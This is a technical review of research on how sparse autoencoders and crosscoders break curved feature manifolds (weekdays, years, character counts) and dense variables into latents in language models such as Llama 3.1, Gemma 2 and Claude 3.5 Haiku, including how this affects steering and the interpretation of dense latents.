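We can check this roughly by hand. The manifold gains latents until adding another would help only as much as using it for the next undiscovered feature. If the manifold has $n$ latents and the SAE has discovered $D$ features, this happens when $\beta\,n^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-1.5}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and 100 million latents in total, $D$ is about 2.9 million.

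### When the radius varies

All points on the toy circle are equally far from the origin, but real features vary in intensity, and the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 look more like cones. Michaud and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin. The loss stopped falling at about $2d$ latents for a manifold in $d$ dimensions, which is four for a circle. The SAEs had apparently learned one latent for each direction along each axis. The same happened with JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. A loss that levels off this early acts like a very large $\beta$, so common manifolds no longer crowd out rare features. Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime.

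The encoder offset probably explains why this seems to conflict with Dorrell's result. Doubling an activation doubles the L1 of every exact code for it, so a finer dictionary still has a lower L1 when the radius varies. But the encoder offset doesn't scale with the activation. Monday's latent in the seven-latent dictionary multiplies a dot product by 2.66 and subtracts 1.66. If Monday's vector has half its usual length, the result is $-0.33$ and the latent stays off. If it has twice its usual length, the latent outputs 3.66 instead of 2. A Tuesday vector of double length also activates Monday's latent, at 1.66. The four latents along the axes need no offset, so they work at every radius.

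If this explanation is right, the protection depends on the type of SAE. A TopK encoder selects latents by comparing them with one another, and lengthening an activation does not change which of its dot products is largest. On a single circle, a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ could therefore keep tiling at any radius. Michaud and colleagues report the test only for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, because nobody knows the real $\alpha$ or $\beta$. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05. If $\alpha$ matches either of the exponents in published scaling laws for language models, 0.07 and 0.34, it is larger than this $\beta$, which would suggest the harmful regime. But this assumes that features follow the same distribution as whatever drives those scaling laws, an idea they call highly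 speculative.

They also ranked latents by how often they are active in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of $-0.74$ and $-0.57$, from which they infer an $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. This appears to be a mistake, because their model sets the exponent to $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the harmful regime could not arise. However, the measurement covers only ranks 100 to 10,000, and tiling would itself distort it.

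A more direct check is to look for crowded decoder directions. When 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.97. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B had a neighbour that close. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 such latents, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, the nearest neighbour of each such latent stayed inactive across more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against huge numbers of latents on a single circle, but weaker evidence against huge numbers on a manifold in six or eight dimensions, where thousands of directions can fit without such close neighbours.

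Later work confirms that geometry affects how much an SAE gains from more latents. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 844 residual-stream Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models. It measured how quickly reconstruction error falls in each layer as the number of latents grows. The curvature of the activations predicted this rate well, including for blocks of layers left out of the fit.

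They also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds to vary intrinsic dimension and curvature separately. Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed exactly flat manifolds almost perfectly.

We can't tell from these rates which regime Gemma Scope is in. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ or $N^{-\beta}$, whichever is slower. A measured exponent of 0.15 could therefore come from feature frequencies or the tiling of common manifolds.

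### Capture, shattering and dilution

The allocation model predicts how many latents a manifold receives but not how they divide the work. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several cases. In the best one, which they call capture, there is a fixed set $S$ of latents, no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension, that rebuilds every point to within some small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

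The same few latents are active for every value of the variable, and their activations change smoothly along the manifold. A researcher who found this set of latents could read the variable's value from their activations.

If the SAE has more latents for the manifold than the manifold has dimensions, it can use different latents in different regions, which is called tiling. Tiling is called shattering if the latents for different regions hardly ever fire together, as when each weekday has its own latent. It is called dilution if the latents' ranges overlap heavily and no small group of latents accounts for the whole manifold. For example, 21 latents might share the weekdays, with eight active on each day and five of those still active the next day. Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the real problem for interpretability, and they say it occurs in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

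The weekday calculation explains shattering better than it explains dilution, since eight active latents per day hardly looks sparse. But neither L1 nor TopK does much to prevent redundancy. Replacing a latent at value 1 with two parallel latents at 0.5 leaves the L1 penalty unchanged. A TopK SAE is not penalized for using all $k$ places, so if $k$ is larger than necessary, it can fill the spare places with latents that each reduce the error a little.

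Capture is also harder for ReLU latents than the definition suggests. A circle centred on the origin has an ambient dimension of two, but two latents with positive values can only reach the points between their directions, so covering the whole circle takes at least three. The four-latent weekday dictionary is compact, but it doesn't meet the definition because it has twice the permitted number of latents and uses different pairs on different days. If the circle is the rim of a cone, as in GPT-2, its ambient dimension is three, and three latents placed widely around the cone can all be active for every value.

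### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Suppose that a manifold lies in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions and that some $m$ latents span exactly this subspace. Suppose also that the dictionary is incoherent, which means that the dot product of any two of its directions is at most $\mu$ in absolute value, with

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2m-1}.$$

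If the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, an idealised sparse decoder with the same dictionary captures it with an error of the same order. The limit on $\mu$ is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that fills six dimensions.

The idealised decoder uses orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts what that latent explains, and repeats this on the remainder, readjusting all the chosen values at each step. These values can be negative. A trained SAE computes all its values in one pass and may choose other latents, so the theorem is about the quality of the dictionary and guarantees nothing about the SAE's own activations. The theorem also covers only one manifold at a time. With four three-dimensional manifolds active together, the same kind of guarantee would have to cover twelve directions and would need $\mu < 1/23$.

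A bigger limitation is that the incoherence condition rules out tiling from the start. Among any three lines through the origin of a plane, two meet at 60 degrees or less, so the absolute dot product of their directions is at least 1/2. A dictionary with $\mu < 1/3$ therefore cannot have a third latent in the plane of a circle. The same holds in more dimensions, because any $m+1$ directions in an $m$-dimensional subspace include a pair with an absolute dot product of at least $1/m$, which exceeds the limit. The theorem shows that a dictionary with exactly the right number of latents for a manifold can capture it, but not that training will find such a dictionary. The L1 calculation suggests that training will often end up with a different one.

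### Forty-eight known manifolds

To see what SAEs learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from known manifolds. It has 48 manifolds, six versions of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred each manifold, scaled it to the same typical size and placed it in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points, using nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25.

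The paper's score tests capture fairly directly. For each manifold, the paper selects the decoder directions that explain most of the manifold's true contribution to the data, using as many directions as the manifold's ambient dimension. It then switches off all other latents and measures how much of the manifold's variation the remaining ones rebuild. The score was best near $k = 4$. Larger $k$ led to dilution, with many redundant latents active at each point and individual latents becoming less specific. With smaller $k$, different manifolds had to share latents. The paper calls this shattering, but it fits the paper's definition only loosely, because latents that several manifolds share are not clean detectors for one region.

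The evidence for an optimum is weaker at low values of $k$. Eight of the nine settings have $k \geq 4$, so the only evidence of what goes wrong below that comes from $k = 3$.

The SAEs also probably do not achieve full capture at $k = 4$. Every data point contains four manifolds, so there is an average of one active latent per manifold. The shapes have ambient dimensions between one and four, with an average of about 2.6, so capturing four of them at once should take around ten active latents. Because every manifold is centred on the origin, two latents with positive values cannot rebuild a whole circle. The best score at $k = 4$ therefore probably reflects the best available compromise. When Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together, the cleanest groups appeared at $k$ between about 8 and 16, much closer to the estimate of ten.

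In the benchmark, exactly four manifolds are active in every data point, so a single value of $k$ can suit all the data points. In a language model, nobody knows how many variables are active on a given token, and the number presumably varies, so a fixed $k$ could be too small for some tokens and too large for others.

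## What do trained sparse autoencoders do with years, weekdays and counts?

Nobody knows in advance which manifolds a language model contains, so researchers test real models with prompts that vary one known variable and little else. Bhalla and colleagues wrote templates such as "They are 34 years old." and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Their nine variables include age, temperature, colour, weekday and year.

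Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on this layer: ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE, nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the smallest subset to learn the most general features. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. They trained the L1 SAEs with several penalty weights, and the others with a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. For the main experiments, they kept only the 16 of their 25 listed SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

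### How many latents does one variable take?

The test for capture is the one from their synthetic benchmark, which they call restricted $R^2$, here with a varying number of latents $n$. The test adds latents one at a time. At each step it takes the decoder direction that explains most of the remaining variation between the prompts for a variable, and then removes everything along that direction. The $n$ chosen latents, at the values the SAE gave them, produce a reconstruction $\hat m^{(n)}$, and the score compares it with the true vectors $m$, whose mean is $\bar m$:

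$$R^2(n) = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat m^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar m\|^2}.$$

If the SAE captures the manifold, $R^2$ gets close to 1 once the number of latents, $n$, reaches the ambient dimension. If seven evenly spaced weekdays have one latent each instead, any $n$ of these latents reconstruct $n$ days and leave the rest at zero, so $R^2 = n/7$. The circle's ambient dimension is two, and $R^2$ is about 29% at $n = 2$.

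In Llama, $R^2$ rose with the number of latents $n$ and levelled off only when $n$ was well beyond the ambient dimension. This is good evidence against capture. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs dilute the manifolds, but the curve alone can't establish this, because a shattered manifold would also need many latents. The curve also averages over all variables and SAE types, so it doesn't show whether the results are better for a simple variable such as age than for a complicated one.

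The selection step may also make the SAEs look worse than they are. In the dictionary with four latents pointing right, up, left and down, once the test has selected "right" and "up" and removed everything along those two directions, nothing remains in the plane for "left" and "down" to explain. The test could then select many irrelevant latents before it reaches these two. But the SAE can't reconstruct the full circle without them, because its latents can't be negative. On an evenly filled circle, "right" and "up" alone give an $R^2$ of 50%. This could explain some of the delay in Llama, though probably not all of it.

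### Digits, decades and days

To see how a variable is split across latents, Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves, which show a latent's activation at each value of the variable. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where place cells in a rat's brain each respond to one part of a room. For the year variable, they used 199 prompts of the form "The date is 1947" and the top ten latents of each SAE. Most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, which were active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

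A latent that responds to 1937, 1947 and 1957 picks out one year in every decade rather than a continuous range of years. This may be partly because of how Llama 3.1 splits numbers into tokens. It groups digits in threes from the left, so 1947 becomes "194" and "7", and the activation in this experiment comes from the "7". A latent for years ending in 7 could therefore be largely a latent for that token.

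This kind of splitting is also less arbitrary than cutting a circle into arcs. The last digit of a year is independent of its decade, so if a model stores the two in separate subspaces, the year is separable in the sense of Engels and colleagues. A researcher who found one latent for "ends in 7" and another for "1940s" could read off the year 1947. However, the decade latents overlap, which makes them harder to read.

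For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues mapped each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which it responds. They sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the weekday circle, ran the SAEs on them, and coloured each point by its most active latent. Different latents were most active around different days. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, like slices of a cake, while L1 SAEs divided it with flat boundaries.

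The cake slices fit the earlier argument that TopK SAEs can keep splitting a circle when its radius varies. But colouring by the most active latent doesn't show the others. The map would look equally tidy whether one latent or eight were active on Mondays, so it can't distinguish shattering from dilution.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed study of a tiled variable concerns line breaks. Many documents wrap their text at a fixed width, and to predict the line breaks, a model has to know whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku put the line breaks in the right places with high probability. Its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token, so the model must have learned to count them.

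A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that describes several layers with one set of latents. In a crosscoder trained on the model, ten of the 10 million latents respond smoothly to the number of characters since the last line break. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two or three are active at once. Together, the ten latents closely reconstruct the average activations for all 150 counts, though the reconstructed curve has slight kinks near each latent's direction.

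The curve of counts lies almost entirely in six dimensions, so using ten latents is not wasteful. The latents still tile the curve, because different latents activate for different counts. These six dimensions also affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the model's representation of that count with those for other line lengths, changing only the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace. This changed whether the model broke the line.

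The curve explained something that the list of latents had left obscure, namely how the model compares the count with the width of the line. An attention head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by taking a dot product between a vector computed from the current token and one computed from the earlier token. Here the current token carries the count $c$, and the previous line break carries the width $w$. If both were stored along single directions, the dot product would be proportional to $c \cdot w$. This simply grows with both numbers and has no peak where they match. If both are stored as angles on a circle, a head can rotate one circle against the other by a fixed angle $\delta$, and the dot product becomes

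$$\cos(\theta_w - \theta_c - \delta),$$

which is largest when the width exceeds the count by a set amount. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. They attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width.

One such head cannot distinguish every distance from the end of the line, because the output of the first is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of all three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which each distance has a distinct position. After finding the first head, the researchers predicted from the geometry that there had to be others.

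One can express the same mechanism in latents, as a table of how strongly each count latent interacts with each width latent through each head. Gurnee and colleagues consider this description true but needlessly complicated, and call the extra effort a "complexity tax".

However, they probably wouldn't have found the curve without the latents, which showed them where to look. They had first tried probes and interventions without success, partly because they were looking for a single direction and partly because they didn't expect the model to store the line width only at line breaks.

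Their results also suggest that, at least for the count manifold, a larger dictionary doesn't keep cutting the manifold finer. Crosscoders of different sizes learned count latents with very similar ranges. Some splitting did occur, but it involved a second variable. For example, three latents covered counts of about 20 to 45. One was active on lines of any width, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.

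### The same count in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a reproduction from T-Tech, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same structure in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line, then found the layer in each model where a linear probe best predicted the number of characters since the last line break.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
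|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In most of the models, the average activations for successive counts formed a smooth curve, in order. GPT-2 was the exception. Size can't be the reason, because the largest GPT-2 has several times as many parameters as Pythia 410M, which did show the curve. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data.

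Public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also have latents with hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma near 69, and the peaks of the top 20 latents cover almost the whole line. Projecting the average activations onto the subspace spanned by these latents barely changes the curve. This result is weaker than the one for Claude, because a projection uses only the latents' directions and doesn't show that their actual values rebuild the curve.

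The results differed from Claude's in two details. The signal was never strongest in the first two layers, whereas Claude already had a precise count after layer 1. Three dimensions held nearly all of the variance, compared with six in Claude. The wrapping may be part of the reason. If every line is about 150 characters long, a token 100 characters into a line is always about 50 from the end, so the averages mix the count with the distance to the end of the line. Claude computes this distance later than the count and stores it in fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues could tell the two apart because they varied the line width.

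Evidence from a different task also supports the geometry. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 compare the target length with the current position, and each responds most at a different stage of the sentence. When the model had to infer the length of random strings from earlier examples, the target lengths and the positions lay on two aligned curves, with the same ripple as in Claude. The study examined the heads directly, without an SAE, so it supports the curve and the comparison but provides no evidence about tiling.

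The picture is less clean for some other ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models to examine four kinds of structure, including the nesting depth of brackets and the order of magnitude of numbers. For brackets in the smaller model, up to 15 of the 20 most relevant latents were selective, meaning their peak was more than three times their mean. For order of magnitude, up to 12 were selective, but the tuning curves were erratic and formed no orderly sequence.

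They classify bracket depth as a clean case of tiling along a one-dimensional curve, which seems generous. In the smaller Gemma model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only depth 0 is clearly different. The probe for depth reached at least 99% accuracy on its training data but only 54% on new data. A model that mostly distinguishes being outside all brackets from being inside some would produce much the same results.

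### Misleading labels

A latent that covers one piece of a manifold is hard to name from the passages that activate it. For example, a latent for "35 to 55 characters into the line" is active on all sorts of words, and a reader who doesn't count characters will see only that the passages contain line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks and couldn't tell them apart until they tested them on synthetic text with known character counts.

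Sinii and Balagansky compared their position latents with public, automatically generated labels. The labels often sounded plausible but didn't mention that the latents track position. Better labelling tools might help, since a latent's role is obvious once its activation is plotted against the right variable, but it is hard to know which variable to try.

### Steering off the curve

To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations and see how its output changes. With an SAE, the vector is usually the decoder direction of one latent. On a curved manifold, this can miss the intended value. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with one latent for each day. If an activation represents Monday and someone adds Thursday's direction with a length of 1, the two vectors largely cancel because they are 154 degrees apart. Their sum has a length of 0.45 and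 points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Doubling the added vector gives a sum of length 1.18 that is closest to Thursday but still 22 degrees away from it.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single latents is often ineffective or brittle. They don't test this on single latents, but experiments with other steering vectors are consistent with it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". In layer 28, they moved the activation from the average for one answer to the average for another, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve fitted through all the averages.

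Probability moved from each day to the next along the curved path, but along the straight path it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs along each path deviated from those the model produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.93 on the straight path and 0.34 on the curved one. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curved path was on average 2.8 times closer to natural outputs.

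*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure for a continuous quantity. The model's predictions follow a bell curve, and the goal was to move its mean from 300 to 500 without changing its width. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700 made the curve much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, while steering along the manifold kept the width about right.

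It is still possible to steer with latents. In the weekday example, one could set Monday's latent to 0 and Thursday's to 1, which moves the representation exactly to Thursday's. But this requires knowing which latents belong to the same variable, and if the SAE dilutes the variable, one may have to change many latents at once.

### Is a tiled description so bad?

An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry, whichever latents it uses. Bhalla and colleagues also make this point, and think the only problem is that the geometry is poorly organised. A comparison of their SAEs supports this view, because the latents' activations on the points of a given manifold matched well across SAEs even though the decoder directions matched poorly. The SAEs therefore appear to capture the same shape but divide it up differently. However, the geometry isn't preserved perfectly.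 Most of the SAEs the researchers kept leave more than a tenth of the variance unexplained, and because that figure is an average over all tokens, it doesn't guarantee that any particular small circle is preserved.

Tiling is even easier to defend for weekdays, because the seven days may not really form a ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B around a curve fitted through the days. Later layers hardly reacted to movement near each day but reacted sharply to movement between days, so the model's behaviour changed in seven steps. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes because they intervened in layer 28, close to the output, where little computation remains to turn a smooth change into steps.

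Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this, but the shift was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The evidence that the circle is continuous is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2024.

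Uncertain prompts didn't fill the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved inwards as the prompt became less certain. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of context, which shifts all seven days together. This shift caused most of the wide scatter in each day's original activations.

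If the model represents weekdays that way, seven latents, one for each day, are a fair description, and each latent's value can stand for how certain that day is. The circular arrangement is still real, but the only part of it that the seven latents leave out is which days are neighbours. This is a defence of shattering but not of dilution, which is mostly what Bhalla and colleagues report in their SAEs for the same model.

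It is also unclear how far the result extends. Part of the sevenfold pattern comes from the model's predictions of weekday names, although a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens. Discrete states are also less surprising for weekdays, since there are only seven, than for a quantity such as colour or temperature, which they did not test. For character counts, two or three neighbouring latents are active at once and their relative strengths locate the count between them, so reading only one loses information.

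## What happens to variables that are active on almost every token?

Weekdays and years come up only occasionally in ordinary text. Other variables, such as the current word's distance from the start of the document, have a value at every token. The density of a variable is the share of tokens on which it is active, or $1 - s$, where $s$ is its sparsity as Engels and colleagues define it.

A variable's density, or how often it is active, is separate from its number of dimensions. The weekday circle has two dimensions but is rarely active. The formality of a text might have only one dimension and a value at every token. The number of characters since the last line break is both dense and multidimensional.

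### The cost of being always on

Over a large amount of text, an SAE's average L0 is the sum of its latents' densities,

$$E[\mathrm{L0}] = \sum_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. A latent that is always on adds 1 to this sum, as much as 10,000 latents that are each active on one token in 10,000. In a TopK SAE with $k = 32$, 20 variables that each need a latent on every token would leave 12 places for everything else.

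An L0 penalty still allows dense latents. If a latent lowers the squared error by $g$ whenever it is active, its net benefit is $p\,(g - \lambda)$, which is positive at any density $p$ as long as $g > \lambda$. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the penalty depends only on the average density, so a few latents can be active on most tokens if the others are rare enough. The penalty does discourage latents for variables that are always present but matter little on any one token.

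Tiling reduces the number of active latents most when a variable is both dense and multidimensional. Fixed axes for the six-dimensional curve of character counts would need up to six active latents on every token, but only two or three of the ten latents that tile the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku's crosscoder are active at once. Tiling also hides the variable's density, because each of the ten latents is active on about a quarter of the tokens on average.

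### One line, two latents

Suppose a model adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream at every token, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $a$ runs from $-1$ for very casual text to $1$ for very formal text. Since a ReLU latent can't be negative, an SAE would normally use one latent for each end:

$$a\,v = \max(a, 0)\,v + \max(-a, 0)\,(-v).$$

A single latent could also represent $a$ if the SAE used $-v$ as a constant offset and gave the latent the value $a + 1$. But if $a$ is spread evenly over its range, the average L1 is 1, compared with 0.5 for the pair. The pair also has a lower L0 if small errors are allowed, because the SAE can leave both latents off when $a$ is near zero, while the single latent can stay off only when $a$ is near $-1$. Most variables are near the middle of their range more often than near one end.

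*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) traces this split to the requirement that latents be non-negative, which sparsity doesn't demand. Its alternative keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative. One latent in such an SAE was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that ordinary SAEs use two latents instead of one for every two-sided axis.

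This is a mild form of splitting. A line through the origin has only two rays, so by Dorrell's argument, dividing it further would not reduce the L1 penalty.

### Noise or signal?

Trained SAEs do contain dense latents, and for a long time many researchers dismissed them. Brian Chen and Joshua Batson of Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that their team had often assumed such latents to be uninterpretable noise. Smith and colleagues tried to get rid of them by changing the penalty to a form equivalent to

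$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the density above which the extra term dominates. This largely eliminated high-density latents in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, with only a modest cost in reconstruction.

But splitting a dense latent also lowers the new penalty. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent with a density of 0.5 has a penalty of 3, while five latents that each cover a fifth of its tokens have a total penalty of 1. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may simply break uninterpretable dense latents into rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the team's notes that describes the method, raised the related objection that the dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace or of a common multidimensional feature.

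The best evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model comes from Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To see whether dense latents come in opposite pairs, they compared the encoder and decoder directions of each latent $i$ with those of every other latent $j$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i, W^{\text{enc}}_j\right)\cos\!\left(W^{\text{dec}}_i, W^{\text{dec}}_j\right).$$

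If both pairs of directions are nearly opposite, both cosines are close to $-1$ and the score is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked that the high scores didn't come from such pairs. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored more than 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, found that the two latents in a pair are never active together. If each has a density of 40%, the line they describe is in use on 80% of tokens, so one latent's density can badly understate the variable's density.

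### The retraining test

If dense latents were a by-product of training, an SAE should produce them whatever activations it receives. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and set the activations to zero within that subspace. They then trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran both tests with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

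Almost no dense latents formed after the dense subspace was removed, but many still formed when the other subspace was removed instead. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps and stayed there with longer training.

This is strong evidence against the idea that SAEs produce dense latents regardless of the data. It doesn't show that each dense latent represents something the model uses. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of many sparse features, which removing the subspace would also remove. The comparison matched the number of latents but not the amount of variance removed. If the dense subspace held far more variance, the result might partly reflect a tendency of SAEs to put dense latents wherever activations vary most. That tendency can't fully explain the result, because apart from one opposite pair, the dense latents did not lie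 mainly along the leading principal components.

The test also doesn't show how many variables the subspace contains. Opposite pairs suggest one-dimensional variables, but Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs can also describe a multidimensional manifold of varying intensity with two opposite latents per axis. The workshop paper found that SAEs trained from different random starting points agreed on the dense subspace but not on the individual latents. One would expect this if the subspace held either a circle, which has no preferred axes, or a round Gaussian cloud, which is separable along any axes. Sun and colleagues did not compute the indices that might distinguish the two.

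### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context binding | Whichever of two ideas in the current text is active | More than 75% of changes under steering go the right way |
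| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some tied to entropy | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share it |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | This predicts the latent's activity with an AUC above 0.75 |
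| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

The nullspace latents show how a variable with almost no direct effect on the output can still matter. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream barely affect these scores, and Sun and colleagues studied the ten with the least effect. At layer 25, 99.6% of latents had little of their encoder direction in the space spanned by those ten. Of the other 0.4%, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

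Before the unembedding, however, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length. If the model adds a large component in a direction that the unembedding ignores, the rescaling shrinks everything else, and the scores move closer together. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 3 and 0, so the first has a probability of 95%. If an extra component doubles the length of the vector, the scores become 1.5 and 0 after rescaling, and the probability falls to 82%. The first token is still more likely, but entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.28 to 0.69 bits.

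One opposite pair of latents appears to work this way. Its activation was strongly correlated with the entropy of the model's predictions, and removing the pair lowered the entropy. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair but kept the rescaling factor at its original value, the effect was much smaller, as expected if the pair acts through rescaling. Every prediction has some degree of confidence, so it makes sense for such a variable to be dense. But other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their role is unknown.

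The context-binding latents are harder to interpret because their meaning seems to change from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent in a pair or the other, then asked another language model which set of examples the continuation resembled. When the examples came from the same document, the second model couldn't tell in 2% to 5% of cases for the pairs that worked best. With examples from other documents, it couldn't tell in 53% to 80% of cases. The model may be using such a direction to store whichever idea is current, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a fixed but very abstract meaning.

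The mix of classes changes through the model. Latents for word type are common in the earliest layers, and those for sentence and paragraph position mostly appear before layer 10. Context-binding latents are concentrated in the middle layers. The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, where many alphabet and nullspace latents appear. The dense subspace is similar across layers 0 to 4, different but stable across layers 10 to 22, and different again at the end.

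Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Chen and Batson had plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features in a transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and most of these involved punctuation and grammar. A transcoder is trained to reproduce what a model's MLPs compute instead of reconstructing an activation. Chen and Batson found no opposite pairs in the transcoder, so the pairing seems to depend on what the dictionary is trained to reproduce.

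### Signals that change slowly

The topic of a document may be active on nearly every token in that document but rarely active in other documents. Its density over a whole corpus is then low, but an SAE still has to use a latent for it on nearly every token in the document. The SAE's loss does not reward this continuity, because it is a sum over tokens and shuffling them would not change it.

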